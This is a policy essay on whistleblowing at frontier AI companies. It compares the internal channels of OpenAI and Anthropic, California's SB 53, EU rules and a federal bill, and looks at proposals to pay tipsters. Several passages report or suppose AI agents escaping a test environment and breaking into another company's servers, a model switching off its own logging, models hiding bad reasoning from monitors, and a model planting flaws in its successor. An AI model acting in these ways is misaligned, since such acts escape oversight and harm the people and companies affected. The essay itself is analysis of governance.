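An AI company's internal channel might help the engineer who knows about the missing test result, but its bug bounty would not. As of January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only major AI companies that had published rules for an internal channel, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI's assessments are detailed, but it is a nonprofit that campaigns for whistleblowers and helps them find lawyers and money.

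### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI published its policy after a public row over its contracts. It had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024. According to AIWI, he thought the company was neglecting safety in order to develop its models faster. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists reported the agreement's terms that May, OpenAI dropped them and said it wouldn't take back anyone's equity.

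In June, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism and to give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

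The complaint to the SEC became public in July. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reports that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations. According to Transformer, the agreements also appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied that it had tried to stop such reports. Its spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, said the company had already removed the terms barring criticism of it. That October, OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns, which it replaced with a 13-page version in January 2026.

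### What the two policies promise

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, published in December 2025, covers only suspected violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it hasn't published, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains further promises to people who report violations.

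| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Misconduct of any kind, and any risk of harm from OpenAI's technology | Suspected violations of the RSP |
| Who handles reports | The Compliance team, with technical experts for safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who doesn't report to that officer |
| Anonymity | Spoken or written reports through the Integrity Line | Reports through NAVEX's software |
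| Access to the board | If Compliance decides to escalate | Quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of confirmed ones involving a material safety risk |
| Deadlines | For misconduct, a reply within two business days and an update within 30 days; none for safety concerns | A "prompt" investigation |
| Appeal | None | None in the RSP |
| Going outside | Any government authority, without telling OpenAI first | No contract terms that could stop people from raising safety concerns publicly |

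OpenAI covers far more subjects, but it investigates only some of them. When someone reports misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or company policy. For an AI safety concern, Compliance instead checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or take it to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI (2026) writes that this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

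This is partly sensible, because a compliance officer shouldn't overrule researchers on a technical question. But if the right people had all the information and still made a reckless decision, compliance could correctly conclude that they had followed the process, and the engineer would learn only that the review was over.

The missing test result could count as either misconduct or a safety concern. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, as an example of a safety concern. The engineer would get an investigation and an update within 30 days if Compliance thought somebody had hidden the result on purpose, but a review with no deadline if it thought the staff had made a judgment about what belonged in the safety report. Compliance may have to choose a category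 before anyone has read the logs.

At Anthropic, whether omitting a test result was a violation would depend largely on which document it was missing from. The company has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including its test results for the models covered. Leaving a result out of that report could violate the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), though Anthropic allows some redactions. An engineer who thought the RSP itself was too weak would have no violation to report. Anthropic has a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements and an alert system for emergencies, but both are separate from the anonymous channel for reporting violations.

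Anthropic also promises to show each final, unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version hides something important. This safeguard is unusual among the companies and agencies described so far. A few managers would find it hard to mislead the public while telling their own staff the truth. But if someone left the test result out of both versions, only people who already knew about the test would notice.

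### Who judges a report, and who hears about it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the RSP, approves Risk Reports with the chief executive, and receives complaints that the company has broken the RSP. An engineer complaining about a Risk Report could therefore be writing to one of the two people who approved it. Jared Kaplan held the post when Anthropic published its reporting policy, which sent complaints about the officer's conduct to the president. The July 2026 RSP promises that a board member will receive complaints about the officer's conduct, and lets staff send any complaint to another executive instead of the officer.

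OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report. After the investigation, however, the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". OpenAI doesn't describe a separate route for complaints about its most senior people. The objection that its channels run through the legal team predates the 2026 policy, which put Compliance in charge. AIWI considers this an improvement but couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from the company's lawyers and executives.

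Neither company has done everything the Right to Warn letter asked for. An anonymous report to OpenAI reaches the board only if staff pass it on. OpenAI's policy covers current employees and contractors, but it protects former employees only under its EU appendix. Anthropic's channel seems open to research partners and outside evaluators, although AIWI was still trying to establish which ones.

Each quarter, Anthropic's board hears about every report of possible noncompliance, including those the company couldn't confirm. If staff had rejected five reports about the same team, each for a plausible reason, the directors could still see that there were five. OpenAI might also give its directors such figures, but it doesn't promise to in its published policy.

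Anonymity may protect an engineer less than either policy implies. OpenAI says it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify a reporter, and staff can ask the reporter questions through the line without learning their identity. But as with reports to regulators, the details of a technical concern could still identify the engineer.

OpenAI's permission to report concerns outside the company covers regulators, law enforcement, legislators and other government bodies, but not journalists or independent researchers. Current and former staff can't reveal trade secrets except in disclosures that the law protects, according to OpenAI (2026). The company also treats taking documents out of its computer systems as misconduct, except where the law protects it. The engineer would need a lawyer's advice before copying the test logs.

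Anthropic's promise about contracts would let the engineer say publicly that a safety report was misleading, but it doesn't permit publishing the logs that prove it.

Employees may also be unable to enforce these promises. American companies can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, and a promise in an internal policy doesn't necessarily give an employee the right to sue. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy that makes its ban on retaliation binding beyond what the law already requires.

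### What AIWI's reviews add

AIWI evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy with the help of lawyers and academics and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI judged that the 2026 policy at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations, so the improvements aren't clear evidence that AIWI's campaign worked.

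AIWI counts the new deadlines among the improvements, but OpenAI sets them out in its section on misconduct. In the section on AI safety concerns, OpenAI says only that Compliance will tell the reporter when its review has finished. People who report AI safety concerns, whom AIWI most wants to help, may therefore benefit least from the deadlines. AIWI also points out that the policy doesn't mention some requirements of California's new AI law, such as monthly updates to a person whose report is under investigation.

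AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* is a broader review of seven frontier AI companies. It found wide differences in what their channels covered, how they protected people from retaliation and how independent the reviewers were. The review used only what the companies had made public, so it could have missed good systems that companies said little about, or given credit for policies that they ignored.

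Some companies disclose very little about their whistleblowing policies. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but didn't publish it, while the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. Transformer reports that one AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch wouldn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get such policies published.

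AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before making a serious report internally. One of its arguments is that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside their company. But AIWI also says that about three quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers reported internally first, so most retaliation cases would involve internal reporters even if reporting internally added no risk. The advice is still reasonable, because a lawyer can help an employee qualify for legal protection before the employer knows about the concern.

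### The only published count

AIWI said in December 2025 that no AI company regularly published how many internal reports it received, how many it confirmed or what happened to the reporters. Anthropic should have such figures, because it has promised to document each report of possible noncompliance along with its findings. It has also promised to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has followed the main procedures of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It says it may announce a confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk, but it doesn't have to.

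The nearest thing to a published figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage work such as safety research. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the assessment or the evidence behind it, and Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks.

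One can infer little from a count of zero. NAVEX's figures for ordinary companies imply that a company with 1,000 employees would receive a report about product quality or safety roughly once every nine years. Anthropic might receive more because it employs many people to think about safety, but they can also raise problems in meetings, and problems that colleagues fix within the week are not counted. The count would also be zero if staff had noticed a problem but were afraid to report it.

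In the same review, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because researchers look for signs of bad intentions in that reasoning. If training punishes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide it while behaving just as badly. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its assessment.

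METR found this by asking a precise question, and nobody had to accuse a colleague or risk a job. It also interviewed one employee who hadn't seen the company's answers, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. However, Anthropic controlled much of METR's access and could review the text before publication, although it made no changes. This is one case, and METR might have learned nothing if Anthropic had been less willing to look again.

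### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

METR was also involved in the best-known dispute over how an AI company treats its safety staff. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

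News came out on 1 October that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and he and Balesni, another researcher, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in. Wang was a program manager on the company's safety team. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

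Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He and his colleagues wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The quotation appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) and two co-authors who share his sympathies.

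Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never finished. According to Koch, Wang said she had opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

The three fired researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, the news outlet that had written about them in September. They also said the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving METR and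 other auditors less access.

OpenAI answered the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but gave no details and didn't connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face break-in.

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three and objected to how they handled information. They disagree about whether the three broke OpenAI's rules and whether that was the real reason for firing them. No court or outside investigator appears to have ruled on either question.

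Proof that the researchers had broken a rule wouldn't show why OpenAI fired them. Suppose 20 employees had opened an email or shared a document without permission in the past year. If OpenAI had fired all 20, its explanation would be convincing. If it had warned 17 and fired only the three who worked most closely on safety, the researchers' explanation would look much stronger. OpenAI could show its disciplinary records to an independent investigator without publishing them.

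The company also has a legitimate interest in punishing leaks. Someone who works with an outside evaluator could share far more than the agreement allows, and that could do harm even if they meant well. Hyundai likewise said it had fired Kim for leaking. In his case, a South Korean government body examined the dispute and ruled for him.

OpenAI's reporting policy gives limited help to anyone in Korbak's position. It encourages staff to discuss safety concerns in their ordinary work and bans retaliation against people who raise them in good faith. But its promise about reporting outside the company covers government authorities, which METR is not, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Someone who deals with an evaluator every day needs to know exactly what the company has authorised. A written list of what METR could see would have protected Korbak if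 he had followed it and given OpenAI better evidence if he hadn't.

### The January 2026 dismissal

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January 2026, accusing her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She said the accusation was absolutely false. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a plan to let adults use ChatGPT for erotic conversations. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

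The fact that she opposed the plan before she was fired doesn't prove that OpenAI fired her for opposing it. An executive responsible for product policy has probably opposed something recently, whatever the reason for firing her. A fair judgment would require knowing what the discrimination complaint said, what evidence OpenAI collected about it, and how the company treated other executives who faced similar complaints.

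### Speaking publicly instead

When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, he disclosed little technical information and mainly gave his opinion of the company's priorities, an opinion outsiders could not check. Yet the dispute over his exit agreement helped to change OpenAI's contracts within weeks, perhaps because anyone could understand a threat to take back an employee's equity.

In August 2024, former OpenAI employees made the more specific claim that GPT-4 had been deployed prematurely in India, in violation of the company's internal safety procedures. Testing the model couldn't have revealed this, but an internal investigator with access to the records could probably settle such a claim in a few days.

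People who speak publicly usually can't show their best evidence, since confidentiality agreements still bind them after they leave. If the AI engineer resigned and said publicly that a safety report was incomplete, the company could deny it, and readers would have to decide whom to trust. The engineer could submit the logs through the internal channel, but then only the company would see them.

Outsiders have revealed some of the most serious incidents. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the July break-in only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and outside investigators found at least one other incident that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. Employees may have reported these incidents through the Integrity Line long before that, but only OpenAI would know.

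## AI disclosure laws and the proposal to pay AI whistleblowers

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires the state's attorney general, from 1 January 2027, to send the legislature and governor a yearly report on the safety disclosures from AI company staff that the office has reviewed. The figures won't include reports that stay inside a company, but AI companies don't regularly publish figures of their own, so this may give outsiders their first regular count.

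### Who can report what in California

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have extra duties, including running an internal channel for anonymous reports.

The law gives special protection to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model that escapes control and injures someone. An engineer who runs safety tests would qualify, but one who writes training code and happens to see the test logs might not. Contractors don't qualify because the California Legislature removed them from an earlier version of the bill.

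These risk staff can report that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model:

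- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but doesn't have to be right.

Employees outside the risk team have a narrower right. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, points out that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee in the state who reports a violation of a state or federal statute, including SB 53. That law doesn't protect an employee who reports a danger when no law has been broken.

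Under SB 53, risk staff can make protected reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or another member of the risk staff with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law doesn't name that office as a protected recipient, so an employee is safer writing to the attorney general.

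A large company's internal channel must let risk staff report anonymously, and the company must update the person who reported every month on the status of its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. This goes further than OpenAI's policy, under which a concern reaches the board only if Compliance passes it on. But the law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and gives the reporter no appeal, so a company could send much the same update every month.

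Companies must also tell risk staff about their rights, either with a workplace notice or in writing every year. Luskin (2025) praised this requirement and the internal channel, though the article is titled *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard would help employees, who usually have difficulty proving a manager's motive. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's treatment of the employee would discourage others from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The judge can also make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

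SB 53 offers no payment for reports. Only the attorney general can sue for its fines, so an insider can't bring a qui tam suit. The fines cover offences such as misleading the public about catastrophic risk or failing to report an incident, but not retaliation.

### The EU's reporting tool

The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, accepts reports through an online tool. Since August 2026, the EU Whistleblowing Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Kodama and Chen explain that this covers employees if EU law governs their contracts. An engineer in Paris would therefore be protected. A colleague in San Francisco could use the same tool but would probably have to rely on American law if the company retaliated.

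The directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). SB 53 sets no such deadlines for California's attorney general.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. They promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information from their work about severe, large-scale risks from the companies' models. The person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information but doesn't have to identify a breach of the law. The risks include harmful manipulation, which isn't on SB 53's list. But employees may have no way to enforce this promise themselves, and Meta hasn't signed the code.

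### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Republican Chuck Grassley and five senators from both parties, would protect current and former employees and contractors throughout the United States, whatever their job. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law related to AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

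Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, the police, any member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The employee could win reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages, including legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. The bill offers no award for the report itself.

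Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the federal bill the strongest proposal so far. They contrast its danger standard with SB 53, which they say protects safety disclosures only if the risk is catastrophic. SB 53 does have that limit for dangers that break no law, but it also protects reports of violations, however small the danger. The federal bill doesn't count breaking a state law as a violation, so an engineer who reported only that a company had broken SB 53 would also have to show a danger, or rely on California's law.

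A year after the bill was introduced in May 2025, Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still listed no later action. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) names Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the main sponsor of the House version. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House and a Senate committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October. The two chambers had yet to agree on a final version.

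Protection could also come through a broader AI law. A June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a part on whistleblowers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years, which might weaken SB 53 while adding federal protection. Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office presented as a single national standard for audits and incident reports.

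By December there were three serious federal bills on frontier AI, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Such a regulator would need staff who can evaluate models, and those staff could also judge technical tips.

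### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, with faster incident reporting, but they don't discuss how it treats whistleblowers. A New York engineer may not need special protection under the act, because the state's general whistleblower law already covers reports of dangers to public health and safety. That law doesn't require the danger to threaten more than 50 people, or the employee to work on risk.

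It is less clear whether Illinois, which also passed a frontier AI law in 2026, protects people who report dangers that break no law. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that most states protect only reports of legal violations, and named New York as the exception. An Illinois engineer with evidence of a lawful danger would therefore be wise to check with a lawyer before assuming that state law offers protection.

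The next table compares the three sets of rules with the clearest terms.

| | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Not passed by mid-October 2026 |
| People protected | Risk staff; general state law covers other employees who report violations | Workers whose contracts come under EU law | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks only | Only through companies' promises in the Code of Practice | Any substantial and specific danger |
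| Double back pay | No | Not required | Yes |
| Payment for a useful report | None | None | None |

### Beri and Baker's proposal

Beri and Baker propose adding a reward for whistleblowers, who would receive a share of any fine. Their AI whistleblower office would take tips from the whole industry, let people report anonymously, and advise employees who aren't sure that what they have seen is a violation. It could also look for smuggled AI chips, or for countries that break an international agreement to limit AI development.

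The proposal suggests starting from the 10 to 30% of fines that the SEC pays whistleblowers. It favors a higher percentage in AI unless the fines are very large, because AI staff may give up unusually well-paid careers in a small industry where most people know each other. The fines should exceed what a company gains by breaking the law.

Their evidence is the sample of 30 well-known, successful whistleblowers, 57 to 67% of whom faced retaliation. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. Fifteen people first reported inside the organisation and at least 25 made their last report outside it, so at least ten must have started inside and later reported outside.

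These figures are much less informative about an ordinary report. Suppose 1,000 employees report dangers to their managers. The managers fix 900 of the problems and punish 45 of the people who reported them. The other 100 employees go to a regulator or the press, and 60 of them suffer retaliation. A list of famous whistleblowers would come almost entirely from those 100, so a researcher sampling it would find that about 60% suffered retaliation and nearly all ended up reporting outside the company. Among all 1,000 employees, 10.5% suffered retaliation and 10% reported outside the company.

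The bias could also work in the other direction. Beri and Baker included only people whose reports succeeded, and employers may treat whistleblowers worse when nobody believes them. Even if the sample of 30 were representative, chance alone would leave wide uncertainty, with the usual statistical margins around their figures ranging from about 39% to 81%.

Many of the cases also involve employers that have little in common with AI companies. The employer was a government body in 43% of cases, and intelligence was the most common field, making up a fifth of the sample. Someone who exposes a spy agency may be prosecuted for revealing state secrets, a risk most AI staff don't face.

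Beri and Baker reply that studies that don't share their bias towards famous cases found similar patterns. But one of those studies is based on interviews with drug-industry whistleblowers, all of whom had also won.

The cases provide little evidence about whether paying whistleblowers works. At least 26 of the 30 people seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, while money played a part for eight. But only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so we can't tell from the sample what the others would have done if offered a reward. The argument for paying whistleblowers relies mainly on existing award programs and experiments. The sample better supports the proposal's call for enough staff, because in at least 40% of cases the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report.

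Beri and Baker raise a political objection to their own proposal, in addition to the familiar worries about false tips and weakened moral motives. If lawmakers introduced very large fines and awards at once, AI companies might fight later rules harder, or use the generous program as a reason to resist audits. Beri and Baker suggest that the program could start with a few laws and expand. They know of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Wu (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than theirs.

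### What a share of the fine is worth

SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower who received 10 to 30% of it would get $100,000 to $300,000. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The whistleblower award would have replaced 5 to 15% of that equity. To pay $2 million, the state would have to collect about $6.7 million at the 30% rate (seven violations with the maximum fine) or $20 million at the 10% rate (20 violations).

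This assumes that the engineer is sure of winning. If a true tip had a one in five chance of leading to a fine, the fine would have to be over $33 million for a 30% share to be worth $2 million on average.

Copying the SEC's rules would make things worse. The SEC pays only if sanctions exceed $1 million, and the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is exactly $1 million, so the engineer would get nothing. For the engineer to be paid, the attorney general would have to prove a second violation, such as the company also breaking its own published safety framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, well above the threshold, but the California Legislature reduced it.

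European fines can be much larger. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU doesn't share fines with tipsters, but the next table shows what they would receive if it did.

| | Maximum fine | 10% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
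| SB 53 before the reduction | $10 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| EU, small developer | €15 million | €1.5 million | €4.5 million |
| EU, developer with €20 billion in turnover | €600 million | €60 million | €180 million |

A regulator could fine a company far less than the maximum. If the Commission fined the largest developer in the table 1% of the maximum, the award would be €600,000 to €1.8 million. Someone who reported the same missing test result could therefore receive a few hundred thousand euros or more than a hundred million, depending on the company's turnover and how large a fine the regulator chose. Neither amount would reflect much about how dangerous the model was or how much the engineer lost.

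The rules on compensation may matter more than an award to someone who loses a job. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. Under the federal bill, an engineer with that pay who was out of work for a year could receive about $1.1 million in double back pay if equity counts, but $480,000 to $620,000 if it doesn't. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably include lost equity, but they want the law to include it explicitly.

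AIWI wants the same change, and fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for companies that violate the bill. Because the bill bans retaliation, the fines would punish a company for firing the engineer, not for hiding the test result. They might deter retaliation much better than back pay, which is a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Fixed awards and a standing fund

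Lawmakers could instead base the award on how serious the danger is, as bug bounties do for software flaws. A confirmed report of a severe danger might earn $3 million and a minor one $100,000, regardless of how much the company is fined.

A fixed award that exceeds the fine could encourage collusion, which Beri and Baker mention as a reason to keep awards below fines. If the fine is $1 million and the award is $3 million, a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the $2 million difference. A large AI company wouldn't risk a scandal for that amount, but a single manager working with a friend might. The office could discourage this by refusing to pay anyone who helped cause the violation and by paying awards in instalments over several years.

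The awards would also need a source of money other than fines. Suppose ten AI developers each paid $5 million a year into a fund. Forty staff at $400,000 each would cost $16 million, leaving enough for 11 awards of $3 million. If 20 people deserved an award that year, the fund would have to delay or reduce payments. Awards based on fines avoid this problem because each fine provides the money for the award. Developers who pay into the fund should have no say in who receives an award.

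A fund's main attraction is that it could pay for reports of dangerous but lawful conduct, which never lead to fines. But someone would have to decide what counts as dangerous without a law or a court to rely on. A panel of experts could decide, but many of the people with the right knowledge work for AI companies or hope to. The fund could instead pay whenever a report made a company change its practices, but then the company could block the award by changing nothing.

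A fixed award would also depend more on the panel's ability to recognise a false report, because no court case would test the evidence. This is a reason to start with modest awards and raise them as the panel gains experience.

A fund could also pay people sooner. A dismissed engineer needs a lawyer and an income within weeks, while the drug-industry cases took nearly five years on average. AIWI already offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers. A public fund could do the same on a larger scale, perhaps by paying part of a whistleblower's salary until the case ends. It could treat the money as an advance on any later award.

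### A concealed test result

The engineer's case fits SB 53 fairly well. A large developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and must not make materially misleading statements about such risks. A model that switches off its own logging might be evading its developer's control, so hiding the trial's result could be a violation. The company could reply that it owed the public only a summary, or that it left the result out in good faith because the trial was flawed. The attorney general would need the logs, and someone who can read them, to judge those defences.

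SB 53 requires companies to report within 15 days if a model deceives them to defeat their controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The engineer's colleagues therefore had nothing to report under this rule if they were testing whether the model would tamper with its logs, but they might have missed a legal deadline, as well as leaving out a result, if they had only asked it to fix some code.

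### An unreported escape

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, enters another company's servers and causes $2 million in damage before staff stop it. Nobody is hurt, and the developer tells no one. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face in July 2026. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government about the risk beforehand.

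It is also uncertain whether SB 53 would require the developer to report the escape. Losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. The escape could be reportable if the agent deceived its developer, but an agent that simply exploited a software flaw may not have deceived anyone. The employee might therefore have no violation to report. Risk staff could still say that the escape revealed a catastrophic danger, if they had reason to think the next one could be much worse. An engineer from another team would have little protection.

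Europe's rules seem stricter. Developers that signed the Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, so the developer could argue that the rules didn't yet apply to this one. The federal bill would protect an employee who told a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger. If the agent had copied the model itself to an outside server, the employee could also report a security lapse.

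After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A clear duty to report model escapes would also help employees, because any employee in the country could safely report a breach of that duty if the federal whistleblower bill passed.

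Unlike a hidden test result, an agent's escape may be noticed by someone outside the company. An insider could reveal which developer's agent broke in and whether that agent had escaped before, which the victim may not know even with its own logs.

### A lawful practice that an engineer thinks dangerous

Suppose a company lets one AI model train its successor overnight with nobody watching. Its published safety framework allows this, and the company has told the truth about it. An engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will plant a hidden flaw that later kills thousands of people. Most of the engineer's colleagues think the chance is close to zero.

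SB 53 would protect the engineer only if the engineer was on the risk staff and had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger. The law sets a minimum number of people who must be at risk but no minimum probability of harm. A judge would have to decide whether a 1% chance was enough, and whether the engineer's estimate was reasonable when most colleagues disagreed. Under New York's general law or the federal bill, the engineer would not have to meet the test of 50 deaths but would still face the argument about probability. In Europe, the engineer could rely on the promise in the Code of Practice if the company had signed the code.

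None of the existing award programs would pay for this kind of report, since there is no conduct to fine. It is also the hardest kind to judge, because an honest engineer and an honest manager could draw different conclusions from the same facts.

The table shows how each route would probably handle the three reports.

| Route | Hidden test result | Unreported escape | Lawful but dangerous practice |
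|---|---|---|---|
| Company's channel | Can investigate, if it is independent enough | Can investigate quickly | May find that staff followed the rules |
| California's attorney general | Possible fine of up to $1 million | Fine only if the escape meets SB 53's definition | Can listen, but has nothing to fine |
| European AI Office | Possible breach | Possible breach, if the rules cover the model | Can ask questions |
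| Congress, under the federal bill | Protected if there is a danger or a federal violation | Protected on the same terms | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific |
| SEC award | Possible if the company misled investors | Possible if the company misled investors | Unlikely |
| Qui tam suit | Possible if the omission helped sell the model to the government | Possible if hiding the escape kept government money coming | Unlikely |
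| Bug bounty | May pay an outsider who repeats the behaviour | May pay an outsider who finds the same flaw | No |
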